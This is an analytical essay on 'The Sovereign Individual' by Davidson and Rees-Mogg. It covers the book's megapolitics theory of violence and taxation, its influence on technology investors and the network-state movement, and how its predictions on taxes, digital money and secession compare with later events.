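# The Sovereign Individual and its megapolitics thesis in the age of AI

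## The book, its authors and its revival among technology investors

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg argued that the size and strength of governments depend on how profitable violence is. They predicted that computers and encryption would let people earn and keep wealth where force could not reach it. Nation-states would then lose much of their power to tax, and would shrink, break up or have to compete for rich residents.

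The authors called their study of these forces megapolitics. The title *The Sovereign Individual* refers to the person they expected to benefit, someone who can move money and work easily enough to bargain with a government as a customer does. Simon & Schuster published the book on 1 February 1997 with the subtitle *How to Survive and Thrive During the Collapse of the Welfare State*. Kirkus Reviews found some of its statements "penetrating" and others "appalling". For the 1999 paperback, the Touchstone imprint changed the subtitle to *Mastering the Transition to the Information Age*. Touchstone reissued the book in April 2020 with a two-page preface by Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir.

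### Two forecasters and their subscribers

Davidson, born in 1946, founded the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, and co-wrote an investment newsletter called *Strategic Investment*. Rees-Mogg edited *The Times* of London from 1967 to 1981. According to HuffPost UK, he was also vice chairman of the BBC, chaired the Arts Council and received a life peerage in 1988. He died on 29 December 2012. The Herald, in *Life peer, commentator and former editor of The Times*, remarked that few figures were more establishment, though he had a radical streak. He also had a reputation for making unreliable predictions. Blackburn, in *The life and times of Lord Rees-Mogg*, traces the nickname "Mystic Mogg" to the aftermath of the Conservatives' defeat in 1997, the year the book was published, when Rees-Mogg proposed the politician Alan Clark as the popular leader who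 could answer Tony Blair.

The two men had already written two books together, *Blood in the Streets: Investment Profits in a World Gone Mad* (1987) and *The Great Reckoning* (1991), which was about a coming depression. The publisher's blurb for *The Sovereign Individual* says the first predicted disaster on Wall Street and the second the collapse of the Soviet Union and the civil war in Yugoslavia. (The blurb calls the Wall Street disaster "Black Tuesday", a day in the 1929 crash. The 1987 crash was on Black Monday.) The blurb doesn't mention failed predictions, such as Davidson's claim in 1993 that he was as sure Bill Clinton would serve only one term as he was that the sun would rise.

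*The Sovereign Individual* was the third in a series of advice books for investors, so besides explaining why its authors thought the welfare state was doomed, it had to tell readers what to do about it and where to keep their money. The sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) write in *Sociology and the Politics of AI* that the book treats citizenship as a portfolio, which the reader can optimise across residence, nationality and assets. PocketBook's listing for the current edition still describes the authors as "renowned investment advisors" with strategies for adapting financially.

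Investment advice also has its own standard of success. It can be reasonable to pay for warnings that mostly don't come true, because a subscriber who moves some savings abroad after a false alarm loses only a little, while one who ignores a true alarm may lose everything. That standard doesn't apply to a general claim about where political power is heading, and most of the book's later admirers have praised it for making such a claim.

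Some of the first readers of *The Sovereign Individual* came from outside the newsletter trade. On 13 December 1997, a subscriber to the cypherpunks mailing list forwarded a bookseller's notice of the book under the heading *Not quite as much Blood in the Streets*, and commented that the internet teaches even old dogs new tricks. The list's members wanted to use encryption to keep governments out of private life. The bookseller, the libertarian Laissez Faire Books, had listed the book on its investment page.

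### The revival

Thiel is the most important of the later promoters. Gane and Burrows, citing a 2014 article in *Forbes*, report that he has called it the most influential book he has read. Most Recommended Books, a website that collects endorsements, attributes a weaker statement to him, that it is one of the books that "tremendously influenced" him. In his preface, Thiel admires the authors for applying reason to matters that he thinks modern people prefer to leave to chance or fate. HeTHinks they correctly identified several trends that were still running in 2020, namely winner-take-all economics, competition between jurisdictions, the move away from mass production and the obsolescence of war between states, which he qualifies as "arguable". He concedes that they missed the rise of China.

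Erik Torenberg, a venture capitalist, took an explicit plan for making money from it. The book's basic idea, in Torenberg's *The Sovereign Individual Investment Thesis*, is that people will stop being citizens of governments and become their customers. Citizenship, on this view, will go the way of chivalry, a practical arrangement for protection that people dropped once better protection came along. Torenberg then derives a chain of consequences:

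- The internet gives people in poor countries the education and skills of people in rich ones, so companies hire them at lower cost.
- Growth and tax revenue rise in developing countries and fall in developed ones.
- Governments in developed countries make up the loss by printing money, raising taxes and making it harder to leave.
- Printed money raises demand for bitcoin, which no government can inflate, and higher taxes raise demand for charter cities, which are new settlements with their own laws.

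Every link in that chain is open to question, but it shows how a venture investor could use the book's political forecast as a list of things to buy. Torenberg also credits the authors with having predicted the iPhone, cryptocurrency and the unrest that follows rising inequality, while admitting that their other books did less well.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the founders of the payments company Stripe that he had read nothing more thought-provoking than *The Sovereign Individual* on how the 21st century is unfolding. In the same answer, which Quartz reprinted, he said many of its ideas were fast becoming conventional wisdom and many others were still heretical. Naval Ravikant, co-founder of the start-up funding site AngelList, called it the best book he had read since Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, though "far less mainstream",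 according to Navalmanack. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, found it ahead of its time and full of original thinking, with "some really out there stuff too", according to Most Recommended Books.

Nearly all of these readers admire the book's foresight, but the economist Glen Weyl argues in *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022) that it showed little. Weyl points out that J. C. R. Licklider, one of the founders of the internet, had set out almost all of the technological vision in a 1979 paper, "Computers and Government". By 1992, Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg cite, had turned the same ideas into popular fiction. Weyl relies on memory to argue that the political slant was also unoriginal. Weyl once belonged to Silicon Valley's circle of Objectivists, the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and recalls the book's social theory as the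 ordinary talk of that scene.

Weyl's charge mostly holds, though he gets one date wrong. He concedes that a couple of the ideas feature mainly in a later Stephenson novel, *Cryptonomicon*, which he says came out in the same year as *The Sovereign Individual*. It came out in 1999, the year of the paperback and two years after the original, so Davidson and Rees-Mogg published those ideas before Stephenson did. The testimony about the Objectivists is hard to check, as Weyl admits. But Andreessen's own recommendation supports Weyl's case, because he suggested reading the book alongside *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, in which the banker Walter Wriston had argued in 1992 that information technology was eroding the power of states. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's contribution was probably to combine a theory of history, a forecast of digital money and a set of instructions for the reader in one book.

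### The network state

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of Coinbase, has built on the book more than anyone else, and his *The Network State* (2022) is the best-known work to draw on it. He also introduced Torenberg to the book. According to Torenberg, Srinivasan likes to say that most books can be reduced to a sentence, whereas many sentences in this one could be expanded into books.

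A network state, as Srinivasan defines it in The Network State's *On Network States*, starts as an online community and ends as a country that other countries recognise. A founder first gathers people around a "moral innovation", a principle that the members hold and the rest of the world rejects, such as "sugar bad". Srinivasan calls this a startup society. Once the members can act together, it becomes a network union. When they pool money to buy homes, offices and shops in clusters around the world, and link the clusters through the internet, it becomes a network archipelago. Members agree to its rules by signing a "social smart contract", software that gives the administrators limited power over their digital accounts and, through electronic locks, their access to the community's buildings. A public count on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to falsify, proves how many members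 there are, what they earn and how much property they hold. If an existing government finds these figures impressive enough to grant diplomatic recognition, the archipelago becomes a network state.

Srinivasan compares this last step to a company listing on a stock exchange. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the plan, since exchanges earn fees from new listings, while governments have little to gain from new sovereigns. He does accept that a startup society would for a long time leave physical crime to the surrounding country's police.

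Srinivasan's emphasis on the freedom to leave plainly owes a debt to Davidson and Rees-Mogg. Anyone may quit a network state at any time and found another, and he counts this freedom as a large part of what makes its government legitimate. Even their vocabulary is still in use. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, devotes a section of *What do I think about network states?* (2022) to Srinivasan's "megapolitical case". But Srinivasan differs fundamentally from the earlier book, whose hero is a lone customer shopping for the best terms. He wants a people with a shared purpose and a national consciousness, and he says that money alone should not buy membership, because for-profit colonies in America failed while religious ones, he argues, had the cohesion to get through the winters.

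Armstrong and Ravikant, who also admire the book, backed the fund that Srinivasan launched in December 2023 to invest in such societies, Vice reported. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group hostile to Armstrong, quotes him as saying "I also believe in exit" and calling it a "backup option". The group also describes Coinbase's investment arm as a major investor in Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone in Honduras.

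### Forecast or programme

Davidson and Rees-Mogg present their argument as a forecast in which technology changes what violence can achieve, governments change in response, and nobody is in charge of the process. In their account, readers can prepare for it, as they would for a change in the climate, but can't vote against it. Thiel ends his preface by writing that "the actions we take today" will determine the outcome, and he offers the book as a way to think about a future that the reader will help to create. The two positions are hard to reconcile in their strong forms, because if present choices can determine more than who does well out of the change, the forces behind it are weaker than Davidson and Rees-Mogg claimed.

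Weyl thinks Thiel all but concedes in the preface that the book is a manifesto. Weyl considers presenting a manifesto as a prophecy an old and dangerous trick, and draws comparisons to *Das Kapital* and *Mein Kampf*. Weyl worries that people who believe the course of history is inevitable stop asking whether they ought to help it along. That worry is reasonable, but the preface is weak evidence that the authors presented a manifesto as a prophecy. Thiel wrote it 23 years after they published, and seven years after Rees-Mogg died, so it shows how Thiel reads the book. Other critics have read the preface in the opposite sense. Open Forum's *The rise of the 'sovereign individual'* has Thiel arguing that deep historical forces, not elections or parliaments, will decide the coming decades. Thiel's two-page preface mentions neither elections nor parliaments, and it closes on human action.

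Gane and Burrows go further than Weyl and read the book as a programme for the exit of an elite from democratic society. They borrow the philosopher Nick Land's term "hyperstition", a fiction that helps to bring about what it describes, and argue that the book matters more for its effects than for its accuracy. They acknowledge that its direct causal influence is "difficult to establish" and describe their method as tracing affinities, which means documenting shared ideas and showing that events are consistent with them. Yet a few pages later they write that the book has "demonstrably shaped" the choices of its most consequential readers, a claim their method can't support. Thiel's statement that the book influenced him is real evidence, but it doesn't show which decisions he would have made differently without it.

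Weyl notes, as do Gane and Burrows, that Thiel has made money from companies that conflict with the book's ideas, above all Palantir, which sells data systems to governments. Weyl infers bad faith, and suspects that admirers who fund nationalist politicians are deliberately hastening the collapse of their own societies. A more ordinary explanation is that people often love a book but run their businesses on other principles.

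Admirers can reply to all of these critics that describing a trend is not the same as wishing for it. Weyl gives this reply some support, granting in the review that the authors expected very few people to find the future they predicted desirable. Their prediction that cornered governments would "turn nasty" and violate human rights also supports it. But they wrote with evident pleasure that in the new order "genius will be unleashed".

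The reply works for the theory of history but less well for the advice. If someone predicts a run on a bank in a newsletter to its depositors and tells them where to move their money, and enough of them act, the prediction comes true partly because of the newsletter. Davidson and Rees-Mogg likewise told wealthy readers that taxation was about to fail and explained how to escape it. How far their advice could help bring about that failure depends on whether governments can stop people from following it. That in turn depends on whether Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right about violence, not on how enthusiastic or alarmed their readers are.

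## Megapolitics and the returns to violence

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's starting point is that people resort to violence because "it often pays". In chapter 1 they compare an army that seizes an oil field with a thug who takes a wallet, since both have found that the simplest way to get money is to take it. A group's return to violence is what it gains by using or threatening force, minus the cost of that force. Megapolitics is the study of the conditions that raise or lower this return.

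Their history of farming, in chapter 3, shows how the theory works. Hunter-gatherers couldn't store much food, so they had little worth stealing, and they could walk away when someone threatened them. Farmers had stores of grain and couldn't leave their fields before the harvest. Plunder became profitable, and so did protection from it. Warriors took as much as a quarter of the grain in exchange for protecting the rest, and used it to found the first states. On this account, force is profitable when people can't easily hide their property or leave. The authors expect computers to make both easier for rich people, in effect putting them back in the forager's position.

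### The four factors

In chapter 2 the authors sort the relevant conditions into four groups, a division they admit is somewhat arbitrary: topography, climate, microbes and technology.

Topography explains why early states grew up on floodplains surrounded by desert, as in Egypt and Mesopotamia. Whoever controlled the irrigation there could starve people who disobeyed. No government has ever held a monopoly of force on the open sea, and *The Sovereign Individual* predicts that the internet will resemble the sea. Climate changes how much food there is to fight over. The book links the cold of the seventeenth century to crop failures, and those failures to the rebellions that broke out from Ireland to Turkey between 1640 and 1650. Microbes can decide a conquest before the armies meet. Malaria kept European soldiers out of tropical Africa until they had quinine, while measles killed people in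 the Americas who had never seen a European.

*The Sovereign Individual* argues that technology has been the most important megapolitical factor in the modern centuries. Technology also changes fast enough to be useful for forecasting, whereas topography hardly changes and nobody can predict when the next plague will come. The authors "cross [their] fingers" and assume that no plague will upset their predictions. Nearly everything in the book therefore depends on how computers change the costs and rewards of force.

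### Five dimensions of technology

Chapter 2 gives five ways in which a technology can affect the distribution of power:

- Offence against defence. When attacking is cheaper than protecting, rulers can project power over long distances and governments merge into larger ones. When protecting is cheaper, large governments break up.
- Cheap infantry weapons. If ordinary people can afford the best weapons and use them without long training, citizens become more equal. An American farmer in Jefferson's day had a hunting rifle that outranged the British soldier's musket. A medieval farmer had a pitchfork, and faced a knight.
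- Scale in violence. If it takes a large organisation to use the prevailing weapons, large governments win. If a small group can hold off a big one, sovereignty fragments.
- Scale in production. When the leading businesses need a large trading area, a government that protects such an area can take enough of the extra wealth to pay for itself. The authors' example is the British Empire.
- Dispersal. Weapons and tools that a few can hoard centralise power, and those that spread widely disperse it.

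The Sovereign Individual uses the machine gun as its example of dispersal. It classes the gun as an essentially defensive weapon, so the balance of offence and defence alone would suggest that it kept governments small. But late in the nineteenth century only the European powers had machine guns, and they used them to expand their colonial empires. After the Second World War almost anyone could get one, and machine guns helped to destroy those empires.

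The 1890s example is a good one, but it also exposes a weakness in the scheme. The five dimensions can point in different directions, and *The Sovereign Individual* gives no rule for weighing them. Its authors know from hindsight that monopoly outweighed defence in the 1890s. The muskets of the French Revolution pose the same problem. They favoured equality because they were cheap and easy to use, but they also favoured large states because they rewarded whoever could field the biggest army. Someone with this list in 1790 could have predicted either the breakup of France or its domination of Europe. For the information age, the authors believe that defence, scale and dispersal all now favour small groups. If even one of these favours large groups instead, the list no longer yields a clear forecast.

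### The argument in five steps

The authors never set out their argument as a list of premises, but it comes to this:

1. People use force when it pays.
2. Governments grow to the size at which force pays best.
3. Microprocessors and encryption make protection cheap and help small groups to resist large ones.
4. Wealth moves online, where force can't reach it.
5. Taxing capacity, the share of a country's income that its government can in practice collect, therefore falls, and governments have to treat people as customers.

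In chapter 1 the authors put the fall in taxing capacity at 50 to 70 percent.

*The Sovereign Individual* predicts a fall in the return to large-scale violence, the kind that armies and tax offices organise, but it does not forecast peace. Chapter 1 carries an epigraph from Isaiah promising that violence will no more be heard in the land, yet a few paragraphs later the book predicts rising crime. It argues that when the return to large-scale violence drops, the return to small-scale violence is likely to jump, because the large organisation that used to suppress gangs no longer has the means to do so. It predicts that drug lords, ethnic gangs and groups like the Russian mafia will grow stronger. A high murder rate would therefore not refute the thesis, and might even support it.

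### War, consent and the size of states

The book's best evidence for its claim that the profits from force determine the size of governments is the case of Poland, in chapter 5. In 1760 the Polish king had 18,000 soldiers and the Polish nobles had 30,000 of their own, so he couldn't make them pay for a larger army. Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose rulers had found ways to bypass their own nobles, each had at least 100,000 soldiers. By 1795 the three had divided all of Poland among themselves. Davidson and Rees-Mogg quote the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who concluded that the states with the most coercive means tended to win wars and that efficiency mattered less.

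An obvious objection is that states also depend on votes and legitimacy. Most people pay most of their taxes without any contact with the police, partly because they accept that the government has a right to the money. The Sovereign Individual answers this in chapter 5 by treating democracy and nationalism as methods of gathering resources for war. A king had to ask magnates for their money, and they could refuse, whereas an elected government asks voters for permission to tax the magnates, which is much easier to get. Nationalism made soldiers cheaper, because men who identify with a country will fight for it at low pay. On this view, the Western democracies outlasted the Soviet Union partly because they let people create wealth before taxing it, and so had more to spend on weapons.

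This explains much about why modern states look alike, but it also concedes much of the objection. If consent makes taxes cheaper to collect and soldiers cheaper to raise, then what people believe changes the return to violence, and belief isn't one of the four factors. The Sovereign Individual answers that beliefs follow material conditions. That may be true over five centuries, but a forecast about a single lifetime needs an estimate of the delay, because a tax system that people still think is fair could long outlast the conditions that produced it.

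### Cheap protection

The claim about protection concerns two different technologies, encryption and guided weapons.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. Making a key costs almost nothing, and each binary digit added to it doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 128-digit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine testing a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher. Digital money can work the same way, with a secret key that authorises each payment. Military force can open a vault but doesn't help anyone guess a key, which is why *The Sovereign Individual* expected the new technology to protect "cyberassets at vanishingly small cost", a phrase Weyl quotes from the book.

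The argument about weapons is weaker. Zimmerman (2024), in *Yes, we still need the military*, quotes a passage where *The Sovereign Individual* claims that microchips have shifted the advantage to the defence. The book's example is the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile that one person can fire from the shoulder, which in its view cancels much of rich states' advantage in air power. Zimmerman, who works in defence at Palantir, agrees that cheap missiles threaten expensive aircraft and ships. But states can buy or build the same missiles in huge quantities, which gives the advantage to whoever has the most factories. China has done this, and the Pentagon has begun to copy it.

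Davidson and Rees-Mogg could reply by citing the machine gun. The colonial powers always had more machine guns than the rebels, but they lost their empires anyway because the rebels only had to make occupation cost more than it brought in. So Zimmerman is probably right about wars between states, but less obviously right about whether a state can hold territory where most people want it gone. Neither case has much to do with ordinary taxation, though. A Stinger makes an air raid more expensive, but it doesn't make taxes harder to collect. If defence is getting cheaper, existing states could become harder to invade and their governments more secure at home.

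### A ruler, a thousand taxpayers and their keys

Davidson and Rees-Mogg predict that encryption will shield so much wealth from taxation that ruling will run at a loss. In a hypothetical example that is not from their book, a ruler taxes 1,000 people, each of whom owns 100, at 40 percent. The tax yields 40,000, and the soldiers and collectors cost 15,000, so the ruler keeps 25,000. If the owners encrypt 70 percent of their wealth and the ruler can tax only the rest, the yield drops to 12,000 and the ruler loses 3,000.

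One ordinary remedy is a 50 percent tax on the remaining 30,000, which would cover the ruler's costs at the expense of whoever couldn't hide their property. Suppose instead that the ruler spends another 3,000 detaining a few owners until they hand over their keys, and that this frightens the others.

| Case | Wealth within reach | Tax at 40 percent | Cost of force | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
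| Nothing hidden | 100,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| 70 percent hidden | 30,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | −3,000 |
| Detention, and everyone gives up their keys | 100,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| The same, after 300 people have left with their wealth | 70,000 | 28,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |

The ruler doesn't need everyone to give in. If all 1,000 people are still in the country, detention covers its own cost and the rest of the government's once owners reveal 15,000 of the 70,000 they have hidden, a little over a fifth.

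Step 4, the claim that online wealth is beyond the reach of force, fails even though the encryption works perfectly in every row of the table. No one can take the coins by force without the key, but they can use force on the person who knows it, and can usually threaten that person's home, family or job.

Real governments rarely need to detain people without trial. Zimmerman points out that most people don't want to risk jail, and that employers who do business in the United States have good reason to report what they pay their staff. Most owners of digital money also buy and sell it through exchanges, which governments can punish. In November 2023 the US Department of Justice announced a $4.3 billion fine against Binance, one of the largest exchanges, and its chief executive stepped down. Even Armstrong's company, Coinbase, works closely with American regulators. Employers and exchanges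 tell the government who owns what, and without that information the ruler in the illustration wouldn't know whom to detain.

In chapter 1, Davidson and Rees-Mogg predict that as income tax becomes uncollectable, governments will turn to harsher exactions and even to hostage-taking, with unlucky individuals "held to ransom in an almost medieval fashion". They also say that violent measures will work only temporarily, if at all. They deserve credit for expecting governments to resist, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest of their theory. If hostage-taking brings in more than it costs, force is still profitable and the state has found a new way to collect. If it brings in less, the theory implies that governments will abandon it.

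The authors' best defence is that hostage-taking can frighten a few rich people but can't replace the routine taxation of millions, since everyone who can leave will do so. The last row of the table gives this some support, since the ruler needs to uncover about half of the remaining hidden wealth to break even once 300 people have gone. But on this argument emigration protects the taxpayer, and encryption only makes it easier to take the money along. Governments can also obstruct emigration. In chapter 5 the authors complain at length about a "Berlin Wall for Capital", their name for a tax that President Clinton proposed in 1995 on wealthy Americans who gave up their citizenship.

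### Who becomes a customer

The argument's last step is that governments less able to tax will treat people as customers. This step owes most to Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice. In *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958), Lane treated a government as a business that sells protection, and asked who controls it. An owner, such as a king, wants low costs and high taxes and keeps the difference. Employees want a large payroll, so they have little interest in cutting costs or taxes. Customers want both to be low. The model of customer control was Venice, where the wholesale merchants who needed protection also ran the government.

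Lane thought that democracy was bringing governments under the control of their customers, but Davidson and Rees-Mogg think employees control modern democracies. They count everyone who receives a benefit as a kind of employee. Their evidence is that the police, courts, prisons and armed forces together take only about a tenth of public spending in the United States. This could equally mean that voters are customers for schools and pensions as well as for protection. Davidson and Rees-Mogg rule that out by reserving the word "customer" for people who pay the bills. Under that definition, customers can't control a system of one person, one vote unless everyone pays about the same.

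Tilly, whom Davidson and Rees-Mogg quote almost as often, also compared states to protection rackets in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), but he stressed what the victims got in return. Rulers needed money for war, people resisted paying, and rulers won their cooperation by offering courts, representation and eventually public services. Davidson and Rees-Mogg see this bargain mainly as a trick for taking people's money. If Tilly is right that it also gave ordinary people claims on the state, then a government short of money can offer the majority more in return for paying, as an alternative to taking hostages or cutting taxes for the rich.

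The economist Mancur Olson raises a harder problem in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which contrasts roving bandits with a stationary one. Roving bandits take everything they find, because the next gang will take whatever they leave. A bandit who controls a territory takes only part of each year's output, and may pay for roads and order, because a richer territory will yield more next year. People are therefore better off under one secure thief than under many competing ones. Olson added that a democratic majority has reason to tax less than a dictator, since its members also earn their living in the economy that high taxes damage. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expect large states to weaken and gangs to multiply, which on Olson's theory should make most people worse off.

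Chapter 3 of The Sovereign Individual describes a fall in the scale of violence that hurt the people who needed protection. By its account, royal authority collapsed in much of Western Europe around the year 1000, and armed knights looted the countryside. The cheapest warhorse and a suit of armour together cost as much as a hundred sheep, far more than a small farmer could pay. Farmers gave their land to the Church or to stronger neighbours in exchange for protection, and became serfs. The chapter also describes an earlier case in which small farmers benefited. After the fall of Rome, they escaped taxes that had taken between a quarter and a third of their output, and they probably lived better for several centuries. But they had empty land to move to and could still fight on foot with weapons they could afford, and both advantages were gone by the year 1000.

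People who can leave today are better placed than those farmers, but they still need somewhere safe to go. Zimmerman quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that if the United States collapsed, moving to Singapore or Estonia wouldn't help for long, because China or Russia would soon control them. The Polish nobles withheld money from their king, and neighbouring states later took their country. Even Venice, the best example of a government that worked for its customers, had a large war fleet that its merchants had to pay for.

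## The book's predictions against the record

Davidson and Rees-Mogg's theory could be wrong in places and still have produced good forecasts, so the forecasts need a separate test. Some are too vague to test fairly, but the rest can each be compared with a published measure. A prediction held if what it described happened on about the predicted scale. It partly held if events moved in the predicted direction but stopped well short, or if only half of it came true. Where a prediction has no date, the test can check only which way the world has moved since 1997.

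| Prediction | Date given | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing capacity falls by 50 to 70 percent | "Within a lifetime" | Tax revenue as a share of GDP | Failed so far |
| People pay income tax at 1990s rates only by choice | Soon after 2000 | Income tax revenue | Failed |
| States can't form a cartel to keep taxes high | None | Tax agreements and tax rates | Partly held |
| Millions shed the obligations of citizenship | 2025 | Renunciations | Failed |
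| The cybereconomy is untaxed and the world's largest economy | 2010s | Digital share of world output | Failed |
| Private money, probably backed by gold, ends inflation | None | Digital money in use, inflation | Partly held |
| Canada breaks up, with Belgium and Italy at risk | None | Borders | Failed so far |
| Incomes grow more unequal within countries and more equal between them | None | Income ratios | Held |
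| A nationalist backlash peaks and then fades | Early decades of the century | Elections and policy | Partly held |
| Large-scale force loses its use, and crime rises | None | Military spending, conflicts, homicide | Failed so far |
| Other legislatures "could" go the way of Peru's | None | None | Too vague |

### Taxes

In chapter 1, Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote that taxing capacity would "plunge". The nearest measure is tax revenue as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, the average was about 33 percent in 1997. It reached a record 34.1 percent in 2024, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. If the prediction had come true, the average would now be between 10 and 17 percent. The American share fell slightly, from about 27 percent to about 26. These figures show what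 governments chose to collect, not the most they could have collected, but a government that had lost half its capacity couldn't have kept collecting as much.

Chapter 7 forecasts that only consumption taxes and head taxes (a fixed sum per person) will remain enforceable. Income tax still brings in about a quarter of all tax revenue in OECD countries, and Weyl found no move towards head taxes.

The authors based their confidence on a calculation. An American in the top 1 percent paid about $125,000 a year in federal income tax. Investing that money at 10 percent for forty years would produce $55 million, and the authors thought anyone would move to Bermuda for that amount. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation assumes that the taxpayer invests all the tax saved and earns just as much in Bermuda. It also ignores inflation, which at 3 percent a year would reduce the $55 million to about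 $17 million in first-year dollars.

Rich people move less than the potential tax savings suggest. In *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (2016), Young, Varner and colleagues used American tax records to follow people earning over $1 million a year. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state in a typical year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population, even though such a move needs no visa and can eliminate their state income tax. Leaving the country for good is rarer still. The US government's published lists of people giving up citizenship peaked at about 6,700 names in 2020, whereas Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected millions of defectors across the rich world by 2025.

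They also thought it "all but impossible" for governments to form a cartel against tax havens, because there were hundreds of jurisdictions and any of them could break ranks. Their evidence was a Seychelles law that gave protection from extradition to anyone who invested $10 million there. The Seychelles repealed it in 2000, after an international anti-money-laundering body had warned banks about the law. Andorra, which they praised for going seven centuries without taxes, introduced an income tax in 2015, and Bermuda, another of their models, has charged large multinationals 15 percent on their profits since 2025.

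The book quotes a colleague of Davidson's who predicted that even a spy inside an offshore bank wouldn't be able to identify the depositors. Governments responded by making the banks identify them. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent levy on their income from the United States unless they reported their American customers. Since 2017, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted a similar system, in which banks report foreign account holders to the local tax authority. Every year, that authority sends the details to the account holders' home countries. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that households still keep wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP offshore. But only about a quarter of it now escapes tax, whereas most of it did before countries began exchanging these details.

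The book's predictions were more accurate for companies. The average corporate tax rate across the countries the OECD tracks fell from 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in 2024, as one would expect if jurisdictions compete for business. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent minimum in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. States can evidently act as a cartel, but they are much better at finding hidden accounts than at keeping corporate tax rates up.

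### An online economy under ordinary law

Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected online commerce to develop in three stages. First, people would use the internet as a catalogue for ordinary purchases. Then they would use it to buy previously impossible services, such as remote medical diagnosis, though still in national currencies and under national law. Online commerce would have large political effects only in the last stage, when payments, profits and investments all moved outside the reach of states.

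The world has reached the second stage and stayed there. The United Nations trade agency, UNCTAD, estimated in 2019 that the digital economy made up between 4.5 and 15.5 percent of world GDP, depending on the definition. Even the top of that range is well below the American economy's share of about a quarter. Governments tax nearly all of the digital economy. A 2018 Supreme Court ruling allowed American states to require out-of-state online sellers to collect sales tax, and since 2023 the European Union has required platforms such as Airbnb to report what their sellers earn. The authors promised "no cybertaxes" in chapter 1 but allowed for consumption taxes in chapter 7, so they hedged on sales taxes, though not on taxes on profits and incomes.

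*The Sovereign Individual* correctly predicted that some participants in the online economy would be as rich as Bill Gates, whose fortune it put at over $10 billion. But their fortunes consist mostly of shares in very large companies with headquarters, payrolls and tax departments. The book also predicted that firms would become temporary, like a film crew, and that permanent jobs would disappear. Amazon, however, employs more than 1.5 million people, and the typical American employee had been in the same job for 3.9 years in 2024, compared with 3.8 in 1996.

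### Digital money

Admirers cite the book's prediction of cybermoney most. In chapter 7, the authors described private digital money that people would send across borders at a keystroke and that nobody could counterfeit and no government could inflate. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, fits much of that description. Its software limits the supply to 21 million coins, and anyone with a key can send them anywhere.

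Unlike bitcoin, the digital money that *The Sovereign Individual* predicted would be backed by gold. A mining company, or a bank such as the Swiss Bank Corporation, would issue digital receipts for the metal, perhaps even for particular bars with their own molecular signatures. The Swiss Bank Corporation merged into UBS the year after the book came out. Weyl objects that bitcoin is the opposite of this, because nothing backs it except agreement among its users. He also estimated in early 2022 that blockchain transactions totaled between $1 billion and $15 billion a day, while currency trades involving the dollar alone totaled about $1 trillion.

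Gold tokens of the kind *The Sovereign Individual* described exist, and in October 2025 they were worth a few billion dollars. Dollar stablecoins, private tokens that a company promises to redeem for one dollar each, were worth over $300 billion. The largest issuer, Tether, keeps more than $100 billion of its reserves in US government debt. Stablecoins therefore help the American government borrow, whereas the book predicted that private money would take away governments' power to finance themselves through their currencies. The book was right on one detail, that holders would accept a lower return than on ordinary money, since most stablecoins pay no interest.

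*The Sovereign Individual* predicted that inflation would end "once and for all", but American consumer prices rose 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022. The book's advice to own gold was much better than its monetary theory. An ounce cost about $350 when the book appeared and more than $4,000 in October 2025.

States have also learned to seize bitcoin. In February 2022 the US Department of Justice seized about 94,000 coins, then worth $3.6 billion, stolen in the 2016 hack of the exchange Bitfinex. Investigators found the keys by decrypting a file in a suspect's online storage account, so they didn't need to break bitcoin's encryption. In October 2025 the department asked a court for the forfeiture of another 127,271 coins, worth about $15 billion. The US government now keeps much of the bitcoin it seizes as a national reserve.

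Tax authorities are making crypto exchanges report on their customers, as they did with banks. Since January 2026, exchanges in the European Union, Britain and dozens of other places have had to record where their customers pay tax and what they trade, and governments will start swapping those records in 2027. American brokers have had to report crypto sales since the 2025 tax year. People who hold their own keys and never use an exchange can still avoid this reporting, and in 2025 Congress repealed a rule that would have covered decentralised trading. They are close to the book's idea of a sovereign individual, but they must find sellers who will take the coins directly. El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021, then made acceptance voluntary in 2025 as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

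### The states that didn't break up

Chapter 8 of *The Sovereign Individual* says it "seems only a matter of time" until a referendum dissolves Canada. The prediction had some basis, since Quebec had voted to stay in 1995 by barely one percentage point. Quebec hasn't voted on independence since, although separatists there and in Alberta were campaigning for referendums in 2026. In Belgium and Italy, separatist parties joined national governments. Bart De Wever, a Flemish nationalist, became Belgium's prime minister in 2025, and Italy's Northern League dropped "Northern" from its name on the ballot.

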